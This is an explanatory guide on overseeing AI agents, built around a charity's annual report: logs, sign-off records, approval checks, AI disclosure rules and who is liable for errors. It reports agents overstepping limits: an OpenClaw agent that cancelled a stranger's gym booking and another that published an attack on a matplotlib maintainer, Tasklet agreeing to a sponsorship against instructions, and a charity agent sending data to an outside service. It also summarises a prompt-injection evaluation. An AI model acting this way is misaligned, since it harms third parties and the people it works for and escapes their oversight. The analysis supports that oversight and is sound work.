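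Mistakes may be difficult to sort out afterwards. In March 2026, the American retailer Target changed its terms so that orders placed by its AI shopping assistant count as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant makes a mistake (Tech Newsday, *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant*, 2026). SlashGear reports that the terms also leave customers to review what the assistant does. PayPal judges sellers' claims for protection by the transaction itself, whether a person or an AI placed the order.

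### How a retry can pay twice

Suppose a charity's agent pays an $800 printing bill. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a failed payment. If it tries again, the service receives a second valid payment order and the charity pays $1,600. Agents are prone to this mistake because they routinely retry after an error.

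A unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key, prevents a repeated request from taking a payment twice. The software creates a new number for each payment before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt at that payment. The service stores the number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result and takes no more money.

Each payment needs its own number, which must stay the same across retries. If the model makes up a new number for each retry, the protection fails, so the program around the model should create the number and keep it. Services may also delete old numbers after a while, so a retry the following week could go through as a new payment.

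Many websites have no such system, and neither does ordinary email. In those cases, the agent should stop after an unclear result so that someone can check the bank account or the sent folder. If the charity's mailing breaks off after 23 emails, the agent should resume with the remaining 17 addresses, because starting over would send the report twice to 23 partners.

### The charity's extra email and its missing table

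When the agent has finished preparing the release, the analyst compares its drafts and its log with the list of expected calls.

| Call | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the website | 1 | 1, waiting for approval |
| Emails to partners | 40 | 41 drafts, none sent |
| Purchases | 0 | 0 |
| Requests to other companies' services | 0 | 1, already completed |

The analyst compares the addresses on the drafts with the list of partners. Each of the 40 partners has one draft. The remaining draft is for an organisation that left the partnership two years ago, and the agent took its address from an old mailing list in the folder. The analyst deletes it, and no harm results. As with the files, a correct count alone would not have been enough.

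Nobody can undo the other call, because the agent has already sent data to an outside charting service. It was making a chart of evictions by village, which it later left out of the report, and it used an app that a colleague had connected months earlier and set to "Always allow". The log includes the text of the request, so the analyst can see that the agent sent a small table and not the whole spreadsheet, which still contained the hidden list of 312 households at the time. If the log had recorded only that the agent contacted the service, the charity would have had to assume that the agent had sent the names too.

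The table could still identify a family, because one village had only one eviction. The analyst disconnects the app, deletes the chart and its data from the service, and checks whether the chart had a public link. The charity then asks the company to delete any copies. Whoever handles data protection at the charity has to decide promptly whether to notify the regulator. These steps limit who else sees the table, but they can't undo the transfer.

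As in the accuracy check, the analyst relies on the log, not the agent's summary. The analyst also checks the mail account's sent folder and the website's activity log. If the agent had been able to spend money, the analyst would also need to check the bank statement.

Even a complete log may not show whether anyone permitted a call. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after a user asked it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's vendor has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate even if nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted the order because the user had given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy stayed in the vendor's system.

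Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company involved would record. The number would be tied to a signed statement of the limits the user approved, and the shop would check the order against those limits before accepting it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides some of this, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require certain agents to keep real-time records, though Luitel notes that it would not expressly require evidence linking the companies' systems.

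### A gym class, a blog post and a sponsorship

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed, by several weeks in some accounts and by months in others. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes messages in which the agent replied that it had tested this by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked it to undo the change, but it could not.

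Andrew had asked only what was possible, so the agent could have answered with a description. It should have needed approval before changing anything that belonged to another person. The agent had already ignored the gym's booking limit, which was a warning to Andrew. The gym's software shares the blame because it reportedly let one customer cancel another's place. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to keep a human reviewing an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services.

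The story may not be entirely true. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age reports that this made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the latest leading models usually refuse to do such things. The government's statement cites ABC's report and gives no evidence of its own.

The attack on a software volunteer is better documented because it was made in a public blog post. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms, dates it to 11 February 2026. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh closed a code contribution from an account run by an OpenClaw agent, and the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human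 to be involved in new code and that he had set this task aside for beginners. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent passed on comments from other people, the operator said they usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied requesting the attack or reading it before publication.

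The operator had deliberately set up the blog without a draft stage, so posts went public without a check. The operator used the blog to follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, which meant the public could read each progress report as soon as the operator could. A rule that held back any post about a named person would have been enough.

A check before posting would not have helped if the operator had ordered the attack. Shambaugh gives that a 20% chance, compared with 75% that the agent acted without direction and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. Nobody has verified the operator's statement. In any case, the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

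One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small company in San Francisco, asked Lee's agent, Tasklet, to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, it wrote to people connected with the event and came to an arrangement with a Swiss businessman. The Star reports that by morning it had agreed, against his instructions, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

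A spending limit on his card would not have prevented this, because the agent promised the money without paying any. Heyneman needed to approve the wording of any message that committed him to something before it was sent. *Acting with AI*, a legal analysis (Yao, 2026), distinguishes arranging access to the event, which Heyneman authorised, from the sponsorship, which he did not. For Yao, much depends on whether the agent ever proposed the sponsorship to him as part of the plan, and the log of their exchanges is the main evidence.

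### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

None of these three cases is known to have involved an outside attacker. But an attacker can use prompt injection to cause the same kinds of harm deliberately. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to measure how often these attacks succeed. In July 2026 the company tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 72 scenarios, running each ten times. A successful attack would have led to an irreversible action such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

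| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no approvals | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

With 720 attempts, OpenAI's figures correspond to 42 successful attacks with automatic review and 137 without it, so review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on that model. The Claude results are much less informative about review, because the models resisted almost every attack without it and left hardly any for auto mode to stop.

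Zero successes also doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about 6% of the time. Ten runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. If they always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 results and would miss a true rate of 4% about 5% of the time.

Anthropic paid for a comparison in which its own product came out ahead, although Trajectory Labs didn't show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand. The testers optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the figures don't show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who kept adjusting an attack until it worked. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI updated its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both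 companies have since released newer models. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, described Anthropic as "making big claims".

The result is a good reason to prefer a model that resists these attacks, but it doesn't justify removing the limits on an agent's access. No attack caused the charity's extra email or its call to the charting service, so a model with a perfect score could have made both mistakes.

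### Tasks that run on a schedule

A scheduled task often runs when nobody is watching, so the user can't stop it partway through. Anthropic advises Cowork users to start with low-risk tasks such as summaries. It tells them to review the results after every run and not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or buy things.

An agent that runs on a schedule also repeats its mistakes. Suppose the charity had an agent email its partners a daily list of vacant flats, and on Friday evening the agent began attaching the wrong file. By Monday morning, it would have sent that file three times to each of 40 organisations, 120 emails in all, and any of those organisations could have opened it.

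The charity can keep most of the convenience by having the scheduled task only draft the email. The agent collects the vacancies and prepares the draft overnight, and a staff member reads and sends it in the morning. If a task has to send messages unattended, it should have a fixed list of recipients and a cap on messages per run. It also needs an end date, because people forget about tasks that seem to be working. Anthropic recommends pausing or deleting tasks that are no longer in use.

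Someone should also receive an alert when a run fails or doesn't start. Otherwise a colleague who notices the missing email may start the task by hand just as the delayed run begins, and every partner will get two copies.

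## Signing off and keeping a record

The annual report, the workbook and the 40 emails are ready, and the agent is waiting for somebody's approval before it uploads or sends anything. The charity's sign-off should show who decided to release the work, which version they saw, what they checked and what they left unchecked.

Whoever signs needs the authority to stop the release and enough time to review the work properly. It helps if that person did not give the agent the task, because people who have worked on a document for days tend to see what they expect. At the charity, the analyst does the checks and the head of communications signs. In a very small organisation, one person may have to do both and should note that in the record.

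A checksum identifies the exact version that someone signed off. A file name can't, because three people may each have a different file called "annual report final". Correcting even a comma changes the checksum, so the corrected file needs a new decision, though probably a quick one.

The record should include what nobody checked. The analyst checked the figure of 312 households against the tenancy spreadsheet but did not check the spreadsheet against the signed tenancy agreements. That may be reasonable, but the head of communications can only accept the gap if they know about it. The charity will also know where to look first if a partner questions the figure in March.

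### What four coding agents leave on record

Software teams have required approvals for years, so their tools are a good place to see what such a record proves. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the main version of the project. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined what vendors publish about this process when an agent writes the change. They follow Treude's suggestion to tie responsibility to events.

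They archived 121 items, a few of them duplicates, as the documents stood on 16 August 2026. The collection covers the documentation of four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls that apply to their output, and 18 policy documents from seven vendors. Farrag and Saber followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automatic checks, review, approval, merging and deployment. They looked for five things, which they call dimensions:

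- authority: who may cause the event
- execution: who did it, and under which account
- verification: who has to check, and whether anything forces them to
- consequence: whether the terms hold the vendor or the user responsible
- record: what evidence remains afterwards

The product documentation describes most of these events in detail, but the terms describe none of them. Five of the nine events don't appear in any of the 18 policy documents, and the words for the other four appear only with other meanings, such as the "assignment" of a contract. The terms therefore require users to check the output but don't specify when or how.

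### Whether a check is compulsory, and whether a person does it

Governance frameworks often rank oversight on a single scale, from a human who approves every step to no human at all. Farrag and Saber started with a scale like this but found that one of Cursor's products didn't fit on it. They instead asked separately whether the product can continue before the check happens and whether a person does the checking.

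| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| The product waits for the check | A required approval before merging, where the team has turned it on | Cursor's approval of low-risk changes; automatic tests that must pass before merging |
| The product continues either way | Advice to review changes before merging | Programs that comment on a change, such as Devin Review |

The four tools differ in whether a person must be involved before a change is merged. GitHub and Anthropic require it in some cases. GitHub's cloud agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can't merge a change that no human has approved until a person steps in. Outside auto mode, Anthropic only advises users to review changes. Devin's documentation recommends human review before merging but doesn't require it. Cursor offers a product that assesses a change's risk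 and can approve the change without a person if the risk is below a limit the team has set.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the same output. A user can delegate the evaluation and still answer for it, so Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction, but they object that someone reading the record later can't tell whether a person or the software judged the change.

GitHub has since moved in the same direction, announcing on 1 September that administrators could let Copilot's review program approve pull requests. The setting is off by default. GitHub also sensibly prevents users from approving pull requests they asked the cloud agent to make, a restriction similar to the charity's arrangement.

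A team can't assume that any of these checks are on. Farrag and Saber classified 18 mechanisms, 15 of which make the product wait. For nine of those 15, at least one vendor did not state the default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it, usually as "off". Users or administrators can turn off or bypass 13 of the 15.

### Why an approval click proves so little

Nothing in the collection records that the user carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but its documented fields don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or what they looked at. The entry for an approval is the same whether the reviewer read every line or never opened the file, and someone who reads everything but merges without submitting a review leaves no record of having read it. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days.

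This problem predates agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% concerned defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that about 15% of comments pointed out possible defects and at least half concerned maintainability. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that programmers committed 70% of changes within 24 hours of sending them out for review.

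These figures don't prove that reviewers were careless. A review with no comments about defects may mean there were none, and a small change doesn't need a day's reading. McIntosh and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they looked at defects after release. In three open-source projects, they found more of them in components whose changes got little discussion in review. Those components may have differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that an approval is more reliable when someone has engaged with the work.

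Peralta and colleagues, whom Farrag and Saber also cite, manually inspected 717 pull requests made by agents. Only 15.4% of the merged ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 33.1% of the rejected ones had no visible reason for the decision. Without a comment, the team can't show that anyone read the change, even if someone did.

Farrag and Saber studied documents, so they can't show how teams behave or whether the missing records have harmed anyone. They found no dispute that depended on a missing approval. They chose the four tools because they were prominent, and left out OpenAI's Codex. Claims that something is missing are also easy to get wrong. Later readers refuted five of the study's eight specific claims of this kind, and Farrag and Saber suggest keeping that rate in mind when judging their main finding.

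The classification of the mechanisms was more reliable. A second person who classified them without seeing the first set of labels agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a check was compulsory and on 11 of 12 about who performed it. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the first question and 0.75 for the second. With so few decisions, the true values could be much lower.

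A form that asks for findings gives better evidence of careful reading than one that contains only ticks, because "last year's figure was 298, not 301" is hard to write without opening the spreadsheet. Someone could still invent a finding, but anyone who checked the source would notice. Some people object that software can't usefully record careful reading, and that a compulsory form would only become another box to tick. This objection is fair for a form that contains only ticks, but weaker for one that asks for findings.

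### Keeping the agent's log

A sign-off records a person's decision, while an audit log automatically records events, with the time and the account behind each one. The charity needs both. It could not have learned from the head of communications' signature that the agent sent a table to a charting service, and the log doesn't show why the charity decided to release the report anyway.

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. They found that 76.1% rated audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents' decisions, and 80.2% said the same of safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks a policy. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company. Their survey shows what executives want, but not whether audit trails or automatic blocks prevent harm.

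They also interviewed ten practitioners, who often valued "decision traces" above ordinary logs. Here, a log records the agent's inputs and outputs, and a trace adds its tool calls and written reasoning. The tool calls are more dependable than the reasoning, which needs the same caution as the PocketOS agent's "confession".

The log should include the permissions the agent had when it acted. One healthcare practitioner described how someone without access to patients' records could get them through an agent that a colleague with access had built and shared. A list of actions alone might not show whose access the agent was using.

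Account names can mislead too. GitHub's cloud agent appears as the author of its changes, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code can post replies in a review discussion under the user's own account, where only a label in the text distinguishes them from the user's replies. The charity's record should therefore name both the analyst and the agent.

The analyst exports the log when the job ends and stores it where the agent can't edit it. People are most likely to reopen this year's figures when they start next year's report, and if a vendor kept logs for only 180 days, this one would be gone by then. The log may contain tenants' details, so the charity should restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

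### Rules that name a responsible person

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest rules on sign-off. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

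The policy also requires an assistant to say explicitly when it has found a bug but can't build or test the fix, because maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes. The assistant must never send a report itself.

The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* set a harder test than a signature, which is easy to give. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Maintainers can ask them to explain how the code works, and may reject a contribution without detailed review if the contributor can't. The charity could do the same at no cost. Before signing, the head of communications can ask the analyst why last year's figure is 298 and expect an answer.

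Other projects are stricter. Matplotlib, the charting library where an agent attacked a volunteer, requires a human to be involved in new code. Most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-written contributions because of poor quality and problems with copyright and licensing, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). The kernel's maintainers allow them and also use AI to review contributions. They run several models on each contribution to filter out invented problems, but a person still has to sign off on it.

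Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which applies to organisations in general, makes human accountability one of its four pillars and adapts the usual advice on human approval to counter automation bias. Farrag and Saber point out that it assigns accountability to roles within an organisation, not to particular records such as an approval. The framework would help the charity decide that the head of communications should answer for the release, but the kernel's rules are more helpful for deciding what that person has to do before signing.

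Companies sometimes add a human check after something goes wrong. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud service had been down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon blamed misconfigured access rather than the agent, and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Reviewing access limits who can cause damage, but it doesn't check the change itself, so an engineer with proper access could still release a bad one.

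### Disclosing the use of AI

For several months in 2026, the kernel's policy also required an "Assisted-by" line on contributions made with AI. At first the line had to name the tool and the model, but later it needed only "LLM" (large language model). The debate over this line included most of the arguments for and against disclosing AI use.

In a discussion on the Linux kernel's mailing list, one maintainer explained that knowing whether AI was used helped them decide how to review a contribution and how urgently. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, initially opposed removing the line disclosing AI use because it was already useful for many contributions. Disclosure can also help after release, since a team that finds one AI-made error may want to recheck other work made the same way.

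Projects also have a legal reason to record which parts of their work humans wrote. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes US Copyright Office guidance that applicants should claim only those parts, which could be difficult without a record. The post also predicts that the Linux kernel's licence will become unenforceable. That seems unlikely, because the kernel contains decades of code written before AI assistants existed.

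Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line in July, arguing that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Pinchart replied that the kernel's other guidelines still asked for disclosure. Disclosure was also hard to enforce, because contributors could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise.

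By October the numbers supported Layton. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in the coming release had the line, although developers were thought to use AI far more widely. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the line. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers need to understand their code and that the choice of tool doesn't matter. The current policy no longer includes the line, but contributors should still describe their use of AI in the message that accompanies the code.

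The kernel's rules may have discouraged contributors from disclosing AI use, because maintainers are free to give AI-assisted work a lower priority or reject it. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a contribution.

A more serious objection is that a label can replace checking. A publisher that prints "AI-generated, may contain errors" on a report is being truthful but leaves readers to find the errors. This can satisfy the EU AI Act's labelling rule without any review. The charity's partners may copy a figure into a funding bid, so a review is far more useful to them than a label.

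The charity does both, and it can describe the checking in its disclosure only because its staff actually did it: "An AI agent helped to update this report. Our staff checked every factual claim against its source."

### The charity's release record

The record fits on one page. The names, dates and checksums are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work | Annual report: PDF and workbook for the website, email to 40 partners |
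| Prepared by | Colin Tsang, analyst, with an AI agent. The saved log gives the product and model version |
| Version | The PDF's SHA-256 checksum begins 7c1e90ab and the workbook's d40f3b62. Full checksums, email text and address list attached |
| Preparation | Backed up 412 files and tested the backup by restoring them. Recorded a baseline. Blocked the agent from the case notes |
| Approvals | Tsang approved the plan. Automated action review handled routine steps. The upload and emails are waiting for this sign-off |
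| File changes | Found one deleted file and two unexpected changes, and restored all three files. Replaced a typed total with its formula |
| Accuracy | Checked all 60 claims and corrected three: last year's households (298, not 301), the rise (4.7%, not 3.7%) and a survey result that covered only renters in arrears |
| Confidential information | Found 312 households' names and addresses on a hidden worksheet and in a pivot table, and three households named in a comment. Made a new workbook and PDF. A repeat search found no tenants' surnames |
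| External calls | Deleted a draft to a former partner, leaving 40. No purchases. The agent had sent a table of evictions by village to a charting service. Disconnected the app, deleted the data there and asked the company to delete any copies |
| Not checked | The tenancy spreadsheet against signed agreements; the national survey's methods; whether the charting company has deleted its copies |
| Still to do | The data protection lead decides whether to notify the regulator by 3 p.m. on Thursday 3 December, 72 hours after Tsang found the transfer |
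| Decision | Release. Ruth Pallister, head of communications, 11:20 a.m., Tuesday 1 December 2026. Read the PDF, opened the workbook and the email attachment, and traced six random claims to their sources |

Checking six of the 60 claims is a better way for Pallister to test whether Tsang did the work than to catch remaining errors. If he had made up the sources for 20 of the claims, a random six would include at least one of those about 92% of the time. If only one error remained among the 60, she would have a 10% chance of picking it, so her check doesn't serve as a second accuracy check.

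After Pallister signs, Tsang approves the upload and the mailing. He then downloads the PDF from the public website and compares its checksum with the one in the record, in case the agent has posted an older version.

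## Who should answer when a check could not have caught the error

The charity's release record shows what its staff checked, but some errors would get past any check they could have made. Vendors' terms make the user responsible for those errors, and courts have their own rules about who pays, but neither the terms nor the rules settle who ought to answer.

Suppose that a week after the release, someone finds the list of 312 households' names and addresses on a public web page. Several tenants have to move, including a woman hiding from a violent former partner, and the moves cost them $50,000 in all. The leak could have happened in three ways:

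- **Ignored warning.** Before the upload, the agent product displayed a message that the file contained 312 names and addresses. The analyst clicked "continue" anyway.
- **Invisible fault.** The analyst did every check in the release record. A fault in the vendor's software had also copied the old workbook to a public page, without leaving an entry in the log.
- **Missing check.** The product used to hold every upload for approval. An update turned this off by default, which the vendor mentioned only in its release notes, and the agent published the old workbook before anyone inspected it.

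### Repairing the harm and deserving blame

Deserving blame and having to pay are separate, though people often assume that each implies the other. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He doesn't deserve blame, though his insurer may still have to pay. An analyst who ignores a warning deserves some blame even if, by luck, nobody opens the page and there is no harm to repair.

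Besides money, the driver owes the family an explanation. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that he can't just call the death bad luck. The parents are entitled to ask what he did and what care he took, and he has to answer them. Kiener holds that people owe such an answer whenever they cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they were as careful as anyone could be.

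### The case for holding the user responsible

The analyst chose to give the job to an agent, and the charity gained several days of the analyst's time. It seems unfair to take that benefit and leave the losses to tenants who had no say. The analyst also knew what the report was for and which information had to stay private, and could have refused to release the report.

A company that hires people to write for it answers for their mistakes. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if the company could avoid that responsibility by using software, it would have a reason to replace its staff even when the software was less accurate. This argument supports holding the charity responsible more than the analyst, who doesn't decide whom the charity employs.

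Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that the user should answer, but argues for it differently. He relies on Promise Theory, which he helped develop to describe systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. Someone who throws a ball can't promise that it will be caught, because the catcher may drop it.

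This leads Burgess to his Downstream Principle, which holds that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The company running the model can decline a prompt, and the agent's software can decline to act on the model's reply. The end user comes last and has "final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". Burgess thinks accepting a vendor's terms also transfers responsibility for safe use to the user, although he admits people often accept them with little thought.

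This supports the vendors less than it may seem to. Burgess makes the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intentions, responsible for protecting the user from harm and for resolving any problems involving outsiders. He holds providers responsible for serious bugs and would shift the blame towards anyone who ran an agent under negligent policies. The user is ultimately responsible for choosing to use the service, which is narrower than answering for everything it does.

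The Downstream Principle works best when the person downstream can see what they are receiving. The analyst could have refused to upload a file after reading a warning about it, but couldn't refuse a copy that the software made without notifying anyone.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The main argument against holding the user responsible is that responsibility normally requires knowledge and control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people can fairly answer for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.

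For ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between operator and manufacturer. It describes how the machine will behave, which lets the operator control it. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible, because everybody knows how candles normally behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no reasonable user expects that.

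Matthias thought that machines which learn while they work would break this arrangement. He imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better programming couldn't have removed all such errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error.

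Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He called this the responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he considered that unrealistic.

The lift is an imperfect comparison because most of today's agents don't retrain themselves during a job, but their behaviour still depends on the files and web pages they happen to read. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) therefore applies Matthias's argument to agents. It argues that users can't predict what an agent will do, even though they prompted it, because it may hallucinate or follow text planted by an attacker.

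Matthias's point about manuals also weakens the vendors' position. Users warned that an agent's actions may not work as intended know to be careful, but the warning doesn't help them predict what the agent will do. By his reasoning, the warning can't give them the control that would justify making them answer for the result.

Vendors can reply that users should supervise the agent. Matthias answered this with the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. He wrote that if every machine could have an expert watching over it, nobody would need the machine. His argument is too strong for the annual report, because checking its 60 claims is quicker than writing it from scratch. But no supervision by the analyst would have revealed the fault in the vendor's upload software.

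### Elish's moral crumple zone

The public tends to find someone to blame even when nobody had much control. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This person is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what went wrong.

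One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the poor display or to managers who had put up with faulty filters for weeks.

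Elish sees the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it. Press reports focused on their confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

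Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that they got far more of the blame than their share of control justified. She is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, but she warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights.

The operator isn't always blamed for an error. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the story became public.

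A signature is good evidence of who accepted the work, but the signer deserves blame only for faults they had a fair chance to notice. After a leak at the charity, the easiest human acts to find are the analyst's click and the head of communications' signature. If the leak came from a fault neither could have seen, the release record could protect them by showing how carefully they had worked. An organisation could misuse sign-off by having one person approve more work than anybody could read. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that deployers already find it difficult to oversee every agent and every decision.

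### Is there really a gap?

Many philosophers reject Matthias's conclusion. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew one was possible and chose to drive. People who knowingly take a risk answer for the harm that results, so losing control later doesn't excuse them.

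The chapter treats users of autonomous machines in the same way. They can't predict a particular accident, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen. Anyone who gives an agent access to tenants' details knows that it might leak them.

This is a good reply to Matthias, but much depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. If it is enough to know that software sometimes leaks data, the charity has knowingly taken a risk just by using email. If the charity had to foresee this particular fault, it would hardly ever be responsible. The driver also knows something specific and can act on it by taking the bus. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

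In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) give another reason to deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that either nobody did wrong, so there is no blame to assign, or someone did, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) direct attention to "control gaps", where someone has less control over a machine than they morally ought to have. The idea fits the missing check well, because the vendor's update took away control that the charity needed.

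Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In one of his examples, an engineer's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up a car whose owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car would not have crashed without both the software's mistake and the poor tyres. The engineer and the owner each owe the victims an explanation, and neither can avoid giving one by blaming the other. In the charity's case, the analyst, the managers and the vendor's engineers could all owe the tenants an explanation, though getting one from so many people would be difficult.

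The philosopher Peter Königs accepts the gap but doesn't consider it a problem, according to Champagne (2025). The Cambridge handbook chapter argues similarly, as a fallback, that an engineer can prevent a repeat by fixing the software and a community can honour a victim without punishing anyone. That may be right about punishment, but the tenants would still have lost $50,000.

### Strict liability or negligence

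For compensation, lawmakers mainly have to choose between negligence, which requires the tenants to prove that somebody was careless, and strict liability, which doesn't. Strict liability could fall on the vendor or the deployer.

Negligence law holds people liable only if they were careless, which gives everyone a reason to take care. But reasonable care is hard to define for a system whose behaviour its deployer can't predict, as Solicitors Journal points out in a 2026 overview. And if the vendor tested its upload software properly and the charity did all its checks, the tenants get no compensation.

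Strict liability would compensate people harmed by such an error even if no one was at fault. The journal describes how some commentators compare AI systems to animals. In common law countries, the keeper of a tame animal is generally liable only if at fault or aware that it is dangerous, while the keeper of a wild one may be liable regardless. A predictable tool that summarises documents might count as tame, and an agent with wide access to files and accounts as wild. Critics say strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike and could discourage useful products. A May 2026 discussion paper on agents from Singapore's IMDA considered strict liability but reached no firm conclusion.

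The case for making vendors pay is strongest for faults that users can't detect. Suppose the upload fault affects one job in 10,000 and costs $50,000 each time, an average of $5 per job, and the vendor could remove it for $1 per job. If users bear the loss, the vendor saves $1 per job by leaving the fault alone. Users can't reduce the risk by being careful, and although they could switch to a safer product, few would know about such a rare problem. If the vendor bears the loss, it saves $4 per job by fixing the fault.

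The same reasoning favours making the deployer pay when it controls the risk, for example by deciding whether an agent can reach case notes. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends putting responsibility on the people who configure an agent, with strict liability to stop firms from avoiding blame by citing the agent's autonomy. A court would still have to decide who is responsible when the vendor chose a setting and the charity never changed it.

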